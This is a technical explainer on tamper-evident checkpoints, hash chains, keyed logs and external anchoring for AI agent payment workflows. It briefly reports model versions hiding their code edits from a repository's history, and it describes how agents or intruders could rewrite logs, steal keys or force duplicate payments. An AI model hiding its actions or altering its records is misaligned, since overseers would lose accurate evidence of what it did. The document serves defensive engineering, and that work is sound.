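# Tamper-evident checkpoints, safe replay and circuit breakers for autonomous agent workflows

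## What goes wrong when an agent stops halfway or its records are altered?

An agent workflow is a multi-step task in which a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use them to pay invoices, order stock, change databases and deploy code. Even when the model chooses well, the process can crash between two steps, a service can fail to answer a request, the workflow can loop forever, or somebody can alter the records of what it did. Engineers use four mechanisms against these failures: checkpoints that expose later tampering, replay that does not repeat finished actions, circuit breakers that stop the workflow at a fixed limit, and reconciliation against a ledger that the agent does not control. All four are older than language models. The new element is the model, which may write a different request the second time it reaches the same step.

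### The loop and its saved state

The core of an agent is a short loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or sending a payment. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

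Some tool calls only read data, but others have side effects, which are changes outside the workflow such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted database row. Restarting the workflow does not undo these changes.

Long tasks are much more likely to be interrupted than short ones. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. Meanwhile, its process may restart, calls to the supplier may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or never. A server that restarts about once a week, at random moments, would interrupt a five-minute task roughly once in 2,000 runs and a three-week task about three times per run.

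Where the software keeps its state determines what survives an interruption. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic first put the harness, the event log and the environment for running code into one container, an isolated package of software on a server. When a container failed, the whole session was lost. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container so that a new harness could read it and continue from the last event.

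A checkpoint is a saved record of a workflow's state from which it can continue. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), checkpoints in common agent frameworks hold data such as the conversation history, the workflow's progress, the outputs of finished tasks and the pending steps. They leave out the files the agent was working on, the programs it had running and the state of every outside service, which is the state that matters for payments.

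Software can resume or replay a workflow from saved state. Resuming loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there, so any step that ran after the checkpoint may run again. Replaying runs the workflow's program again from the top, using recorded results in place of the completed steps. When a replay reaches a finished payment, it reads the bank's earlier response from the record and does not send the payment again. Durable execution, which Prakash explains, is a programming model built on replay. The software records the result of each step that touches the outside world so that the program can rebuild its state after a failure. Both resuming and replaying depend on results that the harness managed to save.

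### Three invoices and one crash

Suppose an agent must pay three invoices through a bank's interface: A for $500, B for $1,200 and C for $800. The harness saves a checkpoint after every completed step. The run goes like this:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint that lists A, B and C as unpaid.
2. The model issues a tool call to pay A, and the harness sends the request to the bank.
3. The harness crashes before it has saved the bank's answer.
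4. A new process starts and loads the checkpoint from step 1.

The checkpoint lists A as unpaid. It would do so whatever happened at the bank.

| At the bank | In the checkpoint | If the agent pays A again | If the agent skips A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank paid A | A unpaid | The supplier receives $1,000 | Correct |
| The request never arrived | A unpaid | Correct | The supplier receives nothing |
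| The bank accepted the request and will pay tonight | A unpaid | The supplier has $1,000 by tomorrow | Correct |
| The bank refused the request | A unpaid | The bank may refuse again | The supplier receives nothing |

A rule based only on the saved state must make the same choice in all four rows, and each choice is wrong in at least one of them. Saving more often does not remove the problem. Writing "about to pay A" before sending the request would usefully mark A as doubtful, but the note would appear in every row, so it could not distinguish them. If the harness wrote "A paid" before sending and the request never arrived, the supplier would go unpaid while the record showed a payment. The harness cannot write to its own disk and move money at the bank in a single act, so a crash can always fall between the two, leaving the harness to find out from the bank whether A was paid.

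After the crash, B and C are pending but A is uncertain, so labelling each effect as either completed or pending is not enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes testing this by stopping the process after several steps, without deleting anything, and checking whether a replacement worker can distinguish completed, pending and uncertain effects using only the saved records.

### Four kinds of trouble

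A workflow can also be left half-finished without a crash. Many agents write short blocks of code that contain several calls. A block might pay A and B, then fail on C because of a misspelled field name. The agent receives an error, rewrites the block and runs the whole thing again, which pays A and B a second time.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often such a recovery does damage, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a test environment in which agents write code against simulated applications. The 13,988 runs included 1,897 failed code blocks with at least one write before the failing line, and in 70.6% of those cases the agent issued the writes again. They then re-executed a sample of 200 episodes and compared database snapshots from before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. Of 143 confirmed partial executions whose outcome they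 could determine, 30 led to a harmful recovery, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. Weighted to the full set of episodes, the rate of harmful recovery is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 cases duplicated an effect. The other ten deleted data or made a wrong new write, such as an order for a product nobody had asked for. The figure is hard to apply to a current payments agent because nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping application, and most come from older models or one small open-weight model. The cause still applies, since any agent that can write to a service can make an ordinary coding error halfway through a task.

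An ambiguous answer is the second kind of trouble. Here the harness is running normally, but the response does not match what happened on the server. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish four ways in which this comes about:

- The harness stops waiting after the bank has begun to process the payment of A.
- The payment has gone through, but the list of transactions does not show it yet.
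- The agent sends A, B and C as one batch, the bank pays two of them, and the response still carries a success code.
- Another process has changed the account since the agent last looked, and the request fails for that reason.

An agent that assumes a request had no effect because it received no response will pay twice in the first case. In the second case, checking the transaction list too quickly will seem to confirm this mistaken assumption.

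Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, consider three ways a harness could respond to an invoice payment of this sort. It can send the request again, and the supplier may be paid twice, receiving $1,000. It can assume success and close the task, and the supplier may get nothing. It can request a refund, and the company may receive $500 that it never paid out. None of these is safe, because the payment has already either gone through or not, and the harness doesn't know which. Databases in a shared transaction have a protocol for resolving this uncertainty after a failure. An outside service usually has no such protocol with its callers, so the uncertainty lasts until the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status query or an identifier by which it recognises a repeated request.

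Tool descriptions seldom help prevent these errors. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools listed through the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to services. The protocol's standard annotations gave only coarse hints about a call and could not fully express any of the guarantees a harness would need to rule out such errors.

The third kind is a loop that does not end. Suppose the bank rejects invoice B because of a wrong account number. The model changes a digit and tries again, and each rejection is added to the prompt for the next attempt. The company pays for every round, and one of the guesses may send the money to a stranger's account. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping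 bound. It describes a real project whose code kept calling the model as long as each output contained another web search request. The message history grew with each round, and the loop had no limit on rounds or time.

Hou and colleagues used a program to analyse the source code of 6,549 agent repositories. It flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, or under 1% of the repositories. The count leaves out a lot because the program looks for loops that are visible in the structure of the code, and an agent that keeps guessing account numbers may leave no such trace. The popular frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers leave them out, switch them off, or put them where they do not cover the repeating path.

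The last kind of failure is a changed or deleted record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists what an adversary can do to the log after taking over the machine that keeps it. In the invoice example, the adversary can change a recorded payment from $1,200 to $1,020, delete the record of the payment of C, or reorder the log so that the manager's approval appears before the payment when it came after. The adversary can also keep two versions of the history and show one to the auditor and the other to the supplier, which cryptographers call equivocation.

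Altered records mislead the resumed agent as well as people who read the log later, because the agent uses the checkpoint as input. If someone changes "A paid" to "A unpaid", the agent sends another $500, even if the model and the bank work correctly. If someone falsely marks B as paid, the agent skips it.

### Who might alter a record

An outsider can profit from a gap in an agent's record without breaking into the machine or altering the record. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a dishonest payee who controls a receipt-confirmation service that the agent calls after each transfer. The payee waits until the money has arrived, then returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. If the agent resumes from a checkpoint older than the transfer, it may pay the payee again.

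Insiders already have access to the systems they might tamper with. The Justice Department cited allegations that the contractor Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 government databases and, roughly a minute after one of the deletions, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The department says he pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026.

The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and stores its logs, may itself have a motive to alter them. If the supplier of invoice B sues over a late payment, the paying company holds the evidence. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges that whoever administers both its log and the program that verifies it can rewrite the entries and recompute the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that a log kept within the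 operator's own systems may show tampering by others, but anyone who relies on it still has to trust the operator.

Finally, an agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log can usually write to the log as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in very rare cases during internal use, earlier versions of that model kept their edits out of a code repository's change history.

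### Four mechanisms, applied to invoice A

A hash chain stores in each record a short fingerprint of the previous one, so if a record is later edited, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next record. Safe replay gives the restarted program the recorded results of finished payments, so it does not repeat those payments. A circuit breaker is a rule outside the model that blocks further calls once a measured quantity, such as the number or total value of payments, crosses a limit. Reconciliation compares each item in the workflow's list of payments with an independent ledger, here the bank's statement.

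After the crash following invoice A, the hash chain still verifies without error, because the bank's answer was never recorded and nobody changed the existing records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint in which experimenters tested this weakness by injecting 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Replay has no recorded answer to reuse for A, so it must either send the request again or stop. A circuit breaker with a limit of $5,000 a day lets the duplicate through, because the three invoices and a second payment of A total only $3,000.

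The bank's statement shows whether payment A went out, but it may arrive after the second $500 has left the account, and a runaway loop can do a lot of damage between statements. The statement also doesn't show who approved invoice B or which instruction led the model to pay it. To find that out, an investigator needs the workflow's own log and some assurance that nobody has rewritten it.

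## How does a hash chain reveal a changed record?

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is one invoice or a year of invoices. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit of the input gives a hash that looks unrelated. Anyone who has kept a record's hash can check whether the record has changed by hashing it again and comparing the two values.

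The comparison is only useful if nobody can find a different record with the same hash. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists three properties of an approved function:

- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, it is infeasible to find another with the same hash. This stops an attacker who finds "B, $1,200" in the log and wants a substitute that fits the existing hash.
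- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two inputs with the same hash. This matters when the attacker writes the record in the first place. Without it, a company could prepare two versions of the record for B, one for $1,200 and one for $1,020, and later show whichever suited it.
- Preimage resistance: given only a hash, it is infeasible to find an input that produces it. The evolving keys described below depend on this.

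NIST rates SHA-256's collision resistance at 128 bits, so finding two inputs with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need roughly ten trillion years. Finding a second preimage, a different input that matches a given record's hash, is harder, at about 242 bits for a one-megabyte record. The older SHA-1 has less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

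### Three invoices in a chain

Storing a hash beside each record achieves little, because whoever edits the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose this time the agent pays all three invoices without crashing, and the harness logs each payment. The hashes below are invented and have only four characters, whereas a real SHA-256 hash is usually written with 64.

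| Position | Record | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, $500, paid | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | B, $1,200, paid | 7c1e | 94ab |
| 3 | C, $800, paid | 94ab | e05d |

Somebody with access to the file now changes B's amount to $1,020. A verifier recomputes the chain from the start, and record 1 matches. For record 2, hashing "B, $1,020, paid" together with 7c1e gives 31f8, but the file contains 94ab, so the comparison fails.

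A more careful attacker also replaces 94ab with 31f8 in the second row. Record 2 now matches its own hash, but record 3 still lists 94ab as the previous hash, so the check fails there. Correcting record 3 changes the last hash, e05d. Once the attacker has updated every hash through the end of the log, only a copy of e05d stored elsewhere can reveal the change.

The mismatch shows where the alteration begins, but an investigator needs a backup to recover the original amount. Agent harnesses also use hash chains for narrower purposes. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses one to record the verdicts on whether each step is finished, so that a third party can check those verdicts from the run's files.

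### Equal records with different hashes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same record can have several byte forms. JSON, the text format that most agent tools use, allows both of these:

`{"invoice": "B", "amount": 1200.00}`

`{"amount":1200,"invoice":"B"}`

Two copies of a checkpoint can contain the same invoice and the same amount but list the fields in a different order. Their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too, and a verifier would report tampering where there was none. This can easily happen when one program writes a checkpoint and another loads it into a database and exports it again.

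The usual remedy is a canonical form, a fixed set of rules that gives each record exactly one sequence of bytes. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines such a form for JSON. A program removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the field names at every level, writes each number in one prescribed way and encodes the result as UTF-8. It leaves lists in their original order because that order carries meaning. Under these rules, both versions of invoice B become the second line above.

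Canonical JSON can also give two different records the same bytes. The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. The bank references 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would produce the same bytes, so somebody could swap one for the other without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text strings.

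CBOR, a binary format for similar kinds of data, needs rules for the same reason. *RFC 8949 CBOR* (RFC Editor, 2020) treats two maps (sets of named fields) as equal whatever the order of their fields, and a decoder can accept a number in a longer encoding than necessary. A later draft from the IETF, the internet's main protocol standards body, describes a deterministic version in which each value takes its preferred encoding, lengths are stated before the content, and fields follow the order of their encoded names. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, and McNally (2025), in *dCBOR*, point out that the original standard leaves some choices to the application. For instance, a team using CBOR should settle whether an amount is the integer 500 or the floating-point number 500.0, because CBOR's general data model treats them as different values.

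A sound byte form also marks where each field ends. Without those marks, a harness that joins the account number 4471 and the amount 500 hashes the text "4471500". Account 447 and amount 1500 give the same text, so an attacker could triple the recorded payment without changing the hash.

Alternatively, the harness can store the exact bytes it hashed, and the verifier can hash those bytes without rebuilding them. This avoids most mismatches caused by formatting, though the program still has to interpret the bytes the same way each time.

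### Three attacks on a plain chain

Anyone can compute SHA-256, including an attacker. An attacker who can write to the whole log has three simple options if no copy of the last hash is kept outside it.

- Edit the last record. The attacker changes C's amount from $800 to $80 and replaces e05d with the hash of the new record. No later record contains the old value, so the chain verifies.
- Cut off the end. The attacker deletes record 3. Records 1 and 2 are still a complete and valid chain, and an agent that relies on them will pay C again.
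- Recompute every hash. The attacker changes B's amount and recalculates each hash from record 2 onward. On an ordinary laptop this takes seconds even for a million short records.

A plain hash chain catches accidental corruption and careless editing. It also catches any change to records that precede a hash stored safely elsewhere. It offers no protection against an attacker who controls every copy.

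### Adding a secret key

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker cannot feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message. HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. If the harness uses HMAC instead of the plain hash at each link, someone who can edit the file but lacks the key can no longer change the last record undetected or recompute the chain.

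An attacker can still delete records from the end of the log without detection. If record 3 is the last record and the attacker deletes it, the tags on records 1 and 2 remain valid because the harness made them, and the attacker doesn't need to create a new tag. The verifier can detect the deletion only if it has the log's expected length from another source.

MACs have another drawback in a dispute, because whoever checks a tag needs the key that made it and could use that key to make others. If B's supplier receives the key to check the log, the company can claim that the supplier forged the entry. A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public one for checking, so the supplier can verify entries without being able to create them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that logging schemes based on shared keys cannot support public auditing for this reason, while schemes based on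 public-key cryptography require more computation.

Neither method helps once the attacker has the signing or MAC key. A harness needs its key to write records, so an intruder who takes over the harness can usually use the key and may be able to copy it. The intruder can then change B, recompute the log and give every altered record a valid tag. An operator who wants to rewrite its own history can do the same, because it already has the key. Its signature shows that it endorses the record now, but not whether it signed a different one last month.

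### Keys that change after every record

The damage from a stolen key is smaller if the key can only tag future records. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a scheme in 1998 that achieves this with ordinary hashing. They assume a logging machine that an attacker might capture one day and a trusted machine elsewhere that it contacts only occasionally. At the start, the two machines share a secret key A₀. For each record j, the logging machine then does the following:

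1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret Aⱼ and the record's type, and encrypts the record.
2. It adds the encrypted record and its type to a hash chain.
3. It computes a MAC of the newest chain value, using Aⱼ as the key.
4. It hashes Aⱼ to produce the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁, and permanently erases Aⱼ.

Suppose the harness numbers its payment records from 1 and an attacker takes over just after it finishes record 3. The machine then holds A₄, the key for the next record. To alter the payment of B, the attacker would need A₂, but computing A₂ from A₄ would require reversing the hash function, which preimage resistance rules out. The trusted machine starts from A₀ and hashes forward to whichever key it needs.

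Under this scheme, an attacker who deletes record 3 also cannot continue the log from record 2 or close it with a valid final entry, because the next valid entry would need a tag made with A₃, which no longer exists on the machine. The trusted machine discovers the deletion when the two machines next communicate, but until then it may go unnoticed. The table below compares the protections, assuming that nobody outside has kept the last hash.

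| Attack | Plain chain | Fixed key the attacker lacks | Fixed key the attacker holds | Evolving key, machine captured after record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit C, the last record | Unnoticed | Detected | Unnoticed | Detected |
| Delete C | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Detected at the next contact |
| Change B and recompute | Unnoticed | Detected | Unnoticed | Detected |
| Add a false record 4 | Unnoticed | Detected | Unnoticed | Unnoticed |

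For the last row, Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the attacker gains control, because the machine will log whatever the attacker wants. Without touching the old records, the attacker could leave the real break-in unlogged and record a fake one hours later, so a log with no sign of tampering cannot prove that the machine was still uncompromised at a given time. If the attacker gains control in the short interval before step 4, the record just written is exposed too.

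The scheme also relies on the machine erasing its old keys. Agent workflows can easily violate this requirement because they constantly save their state. If a snapshot of the harness's memory from before the payment of B includes A₂, an attacker who finds the snapshot can forge record 2 and everything after it. Checkpoints and backups must therefore exclude the keys.

Cryptography cannot stop deletion either. To prevent it, Schneier and Kelsey suggest physical media that nobody can overwrite, such as write-once disks or paper printouts. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, since it can send each record there as soon as it is written. Many payment agents run in data centres with such a connection. For them, evolving keys are more useful as protection for records not yet sent.

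### What a checkpoint should contain

Since a resumed agent acts on its checkpoint, the checkpoint needs protection as well as the log. To be tamper-evident, it has to bind several items together. This is what it might contain after the payment of B:

| Item | Value in the example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the workflow | A and B paid, C unpaid | Mark B as unpaid |
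| Latest hash in the log | 94ab | Attach a different history to the same state |
| Length of the log | 2 records | Present a shorter log as complete |
| Version of the code | An identifier for the exact program | Resume the state under a program that reads it differently |
| Circuit breaker's counters | $1,700 paid today, in two payments | Reset the total to zero and gain a fresh $5,000 allowance |

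The latest hash and the length are partly redundant, since a shortened log would no longer contain the hash 94ab. With the length recorded, the verifier knows which record to compare and can detect a missing end immediately.

"Binding" means the harness puts all five items into one canonical record and computes a single MAC or signature over it. If each item had its own tag, an attacker could combine this afternoon's state with this morning's counters, and every tag would still be valid. The record should also name the workflow, because otherwise two workflows that share a key might accept each other's checkpoints. A checkpoint that meets these requirements can still be out of date, and solving that problem requires help from outside the operator's systems.

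*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on agents that work through many tasks unattended, proves what a design of this type can detect. Its harness, LoopHarness, keeps the agent's persistent memory as a log and uses HMAC to compute a tag for each entry from the entry's position, its content and the previous tag. A checkpoint authenticates the latest tag, the log's length and the counters that limit the agent's actions. The checkpoint covers most of the items in the table, but not the code version.

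The lemma has three assumptions:

- The MAC is unforgeable, even for an attacker who has seen valid tags on messages of the attacker's own choosing.
- The agent cannot get the key, and neither can any untrusted channel that feeds it data.
- The sequence of checkpoints is append-only, so nobody can remove or replace an earlier one.

Under these conditions, the harness detects any inserted, modified or reordered entry the next time it reloads the log, except with negligible probability. It also detects a changed counter and a log shorter than the length recorded in a retained checkpoint.

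The proof concerns the first entry that differs from the honest log. All earlier entries are unchanged, so the previous tag is unchanged too. Each combination of position, content and previous tag has a distinct byte encoding, so the MAC input for the altered entry is a message the harness never tagged. If the verifier accepts the entry, the attacker has forged a tag, which contradicts the first assumption. Deleting entries from the end leaves no altered entry to find, but the verifier can detect the deletion because the log is shorter than the length recorded in the checkpoint.

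An attacker can delete entries written after the most recent checkpoint without detection, because the remaining log still matches the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues save a checkpoint once per iteration of the agent's loop, which leaves one iteration's entries unprotected. An iteration can contain several irreversible actions. If the agent pays A, B and C in one iteration, somebody could remove all three records before the next checkpoint. A payments workflow would do better to save a checkpoint after every payment.

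The second assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. An agent with command-line access to the harness's machine may be able to read a key file stored there. The harness has to keep the key in a separate process, on another machine or in dedicated hardware, and it must also prevent the agent from requesting tags for records it has made up. The third assumption still requires some storage that the attacker cannot rewrite, but the lemma reduces what that storage must hold from the whole log to a series of small checkpoints.

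When LoopHarness finds tampering at startup, it returns to the last checkpoint that still passes verification, or stops if there is none. It restores the log but not the counters. If it restored the counters too, an attacker could damage the log to trigger a rollback and recover an allowance the agent had already used.

Wu and colleagues also simulated 200 episodes of an attack on the component that contains the chain. The attack never succeeded against the full system, but it succeeded in 96% of episodes when they removed the component. The component also checks whether anyone has relabelled untrusted entries as trusted and filters what the agent recalls, so this is weak evidence about the chain itself, and the case for the chain rests mainly on the proof.

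### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

Suppose the supplier in record B wants to confirm that the log contains its $1,200 payment. With a hash chain, the supplier needs every later record to compute the newest hash from B. In a busy company, that could be a million records, many of them about payments to the supplier's competitors.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the supplier needs only a few of them. For example, a run might have four records: the payments of A, B and C, and a final record D that marks the end.

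1. The harness hashes each record separately, which gives four leaves: a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes the leaves in pairs: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results together: root = H(ab, cd).

Changing any record changes its leaf, the hash of the pair above it and the root. To prove that B is in the tree, the company gives the supplier the record for B and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes a and cd and their positions. The supplier hashes the record to get b, combines it with a to get ab, and combines that with cd. If the result equals the root, the tree contains B exactly as shown.

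The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For about a million records, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The supplier doesn't see the other payments, but a hash alone hides a simple record poorly. Somebody who knows the format could try every plausible amount for A until one gave the hash a. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this. Implementations also mark leaves and pairs differently, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

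An inclusion proof shows that the tree contains the payment of B, but it can't rule out a second payment of B or prove that the bank ever sent the money. Its reliability also depends on where the supplier got the root. If the company sends the root with the proof, it can build a new tree with any amount it likes, and the supplier's calculation will still match the root.

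## What must be kept outside the operator's control?

A company that holds its own log, its signing keys and the program that checks them can produce a valid chain for any history it likes. That leaves its auditor and its suppliers with four doubts that the log's own hashes and signatures cannot remove:

- Somebody may have replaced the whole log. Microsoft's *Merkle chain for audit tamper evidence*, a design record for the company's agent governance toolkit, acknowledges that the toolkit's chain gives no protection against this without an outside anchor.
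- Another reader may have seen a different history.
- The checkpoint may be out of date. This morning's checkpoint is just as genuine as this afternoon's.
- The harness may never have recorded some action.

A few bytes held by an outsider can expose a replaced log, a conflicting version or an old checkpoint. Finding an unrecorded action is harder because it requires some control over the channel through which the agent acts.

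### Depositing a hash elsewhere

An anchor is a hash of the log stored where the log's operator cannot change it. Suppose that after every payment, the paying company sends an outside accounting firm the number of records in the log and the newest hash. After the payment of C, the firm holds "3, e05d". In a dispute, the company hands over the log, and the firm recomputes the chain from record 1 and compares the third hash with e05d.

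If someone has changed B to $1,020 and recalculated every later hash, the third hash will differ from the one the firm kept. If someone has deleted C, the log will have two records instead of the three the firm expects. The firm acts as a witness, an outside party that keeps anchors and compares them with later versions of the log. Until the dispute, it learns only how many records there are and when they arrived.

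An anchor protects only the records written before it. If the harness writes ten more records before the next deposit, an intruder with the keys can rewrite all ten without contradicting anything the firm holds.

The deposit also shows the latest date the records could have been written, but not when the events happened. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that when several agents deposit hashes on a blockchain at once, the order of the deposits may depend on fees and network delays. An investigator who needs to know whether B was approved before it was paid has to rely on sequence numbers inside the log.

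Anchors can also expose a forked history, the result of the equivocation described earlier. The company's two logs might share record 1 and differ from record 2 onward. Each log passes every check on its own, including the check of the company's signature. The supplier and the auditor would notice the difference if they compared their newest hashes, but they may not know of each other. A witness can make the comparison for them if it accepts only one hash for each position and both readers consult it. If the company could choose a different witness for each reader, it would escape detection.

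### Whom the reader has to trust

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways of anchoring a log by whom a reader must trust. The table below extends their comparison to write-once storage and hosted witnesses, and also shows how a dishonest party could still mislead a reader.

| Method | What it provides | Whom the reader must trust | Remaining way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator's signature on the newest hash | The holder of the signing key | The holder signs a second version for another reader |
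| Write-once storage | Files that nobody can overwrite for a set period | Whoever administers the storage | The administrator directs readers to a different store |
| Timestamping authority | A signed token with the hash and the time | The authority | The operator obtains tokens for two versions and shows only one |
| Transparency log | An entry in a public, append-only Merkle tree | The log's operator, and observers who compare its roots | The log's operator shows different trees to different readers |
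| Hosted witness | A stored record count and newest hash | The witness | The witness colludes with the operator |
| Public blockchain | A hash in a public transaction | The network's ability to keep running and preserve its past | The operator anchors two versions from two accounts |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for a company that only wants to catch its own employees. They are not enough in a dispute between companies, because the storage administrator works for one of the parties. CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log for its cloud customers, has the same problem. It protects its files with chained digests, but readers still have to trust Amazon, which doesn't help a customer whose dispute is with Amazon.

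Transparency logs first became common as public records of website certificates. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a similar log for agents. The company that runs the agent signs a record of each important action, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the log that receives it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and is not a standard.

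Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers verify a log without first agreeing on an intermediary. Readers must still know which account and which contract (a small program on the blockchain) belong to the company, and the proposed solution is a signed statement from the company naming both. If that account anchors two values for the same batch of records, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Without a known account, the company could use two accounts and later pick the one it preferred.

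The blockchain stores only the hash, so if the company loses the records or refuses to hand them over, the anchor shows that some log existed but not what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a supplier and a customer who already have a contract may find it cheaper and simpler to name a timestamping authority in it and agree on who keeps copies of the records, instead of using a blockchain.

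### The Agent Flight Recorder experiment

The most detailed test of anchoring for agents comes from the same preprint. Its recorder, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each tool call and writes a structured record in deterministic CBOR, with the hash of the previous record inside. After every 100 records it builds a Merkle tree, whose root is Mₜ for batch t, and links the root to the previous batch:

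Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

A separate component publishes the 32-byte value Rₜ on a blockchain. Each value depends on the previous one, so removing a whole batch breaks the link to the next.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the last: plain JSON logging, structured records, a hash chain, Merkle batches and anchoring. They attacked a simulated log of 10,000 events by editing, deleting or reordering events at eight positions spread through the log and at its last two events. In a fourth attack, a second recorder wrote a rival history that branched off at each of ten points, and the verifier compared the rival history's batches with the values anchored for the original.

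| Attack | Plain JSON or structured records | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | All layers, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a rival history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% means that the chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final event both times. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of positions. In a test of all 10,000, the chain would have missed only one. Each test was also a single deterministic run, so the figures don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

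The simulated attacker must also have left the later hashes unchanged, because recalculating them would have defeated the plain chain at every position.

Merkle batches detect an edit to the final event only if the attacker cannot rewrite the stored root. According to the preprint, the batches close the gap at the final event because an altered event no longer matches the leaf committed when the batch closed. But an intruder who controls the machine can alter the event, rebuild the batch's tree and replace the root, and the verifier will then find a match. The preprint describes nothing that would stop this in the configuration without anchoring. A plain hash chain would detect the same edit if the operator deposited its newest hash elsewhere, so the protection comes from the deposit.

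A second weakness is that the newest events in a running system usually sit in a batch that is still filling and has no root. The test did not expose this because its 10,000 events divided exactly into 100 batches, so the final event was in a closed batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues do state that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

The result for rival histories is sounder because it follows from the design. A verifier has no reason to prefer one of two valid logs until one conflicts with a value that neither party can change.

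The protection adds little time. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. The increases are therefore about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the preprint's abstract presents the totals, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the additions. Most of the extra time comes from the hash chain. Roughly one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because closing a batch includes preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. A payment request over the internet often takes longer than that, and the recorder could sign in the background.

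### The price of a shorter window

Frequent anchoring shortens the unprotected window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 deposits on a test network and measured an average of 91,800 units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum and related blockchains charge for computation. They then assumed a fee of 0.01 gwei per unit on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. A gwei is a billionth of an ether, and they priced one ether at $2,500. One deposit therefore costs:

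91,800 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 ≈ $0.0023

For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the operator makes 1,000 deposits and pays $2.30. On Ethereum itself, at an assumed gas price of 30 gwei, each deposit costs 3,000 times as much. The windows below assume one event per second.

| Events per batch | Unprotected window | Cost per 100,000 events on a rollup | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
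| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Fees on these networks change constantly, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The windows also exclude the time the network takes to confirm a transaction.

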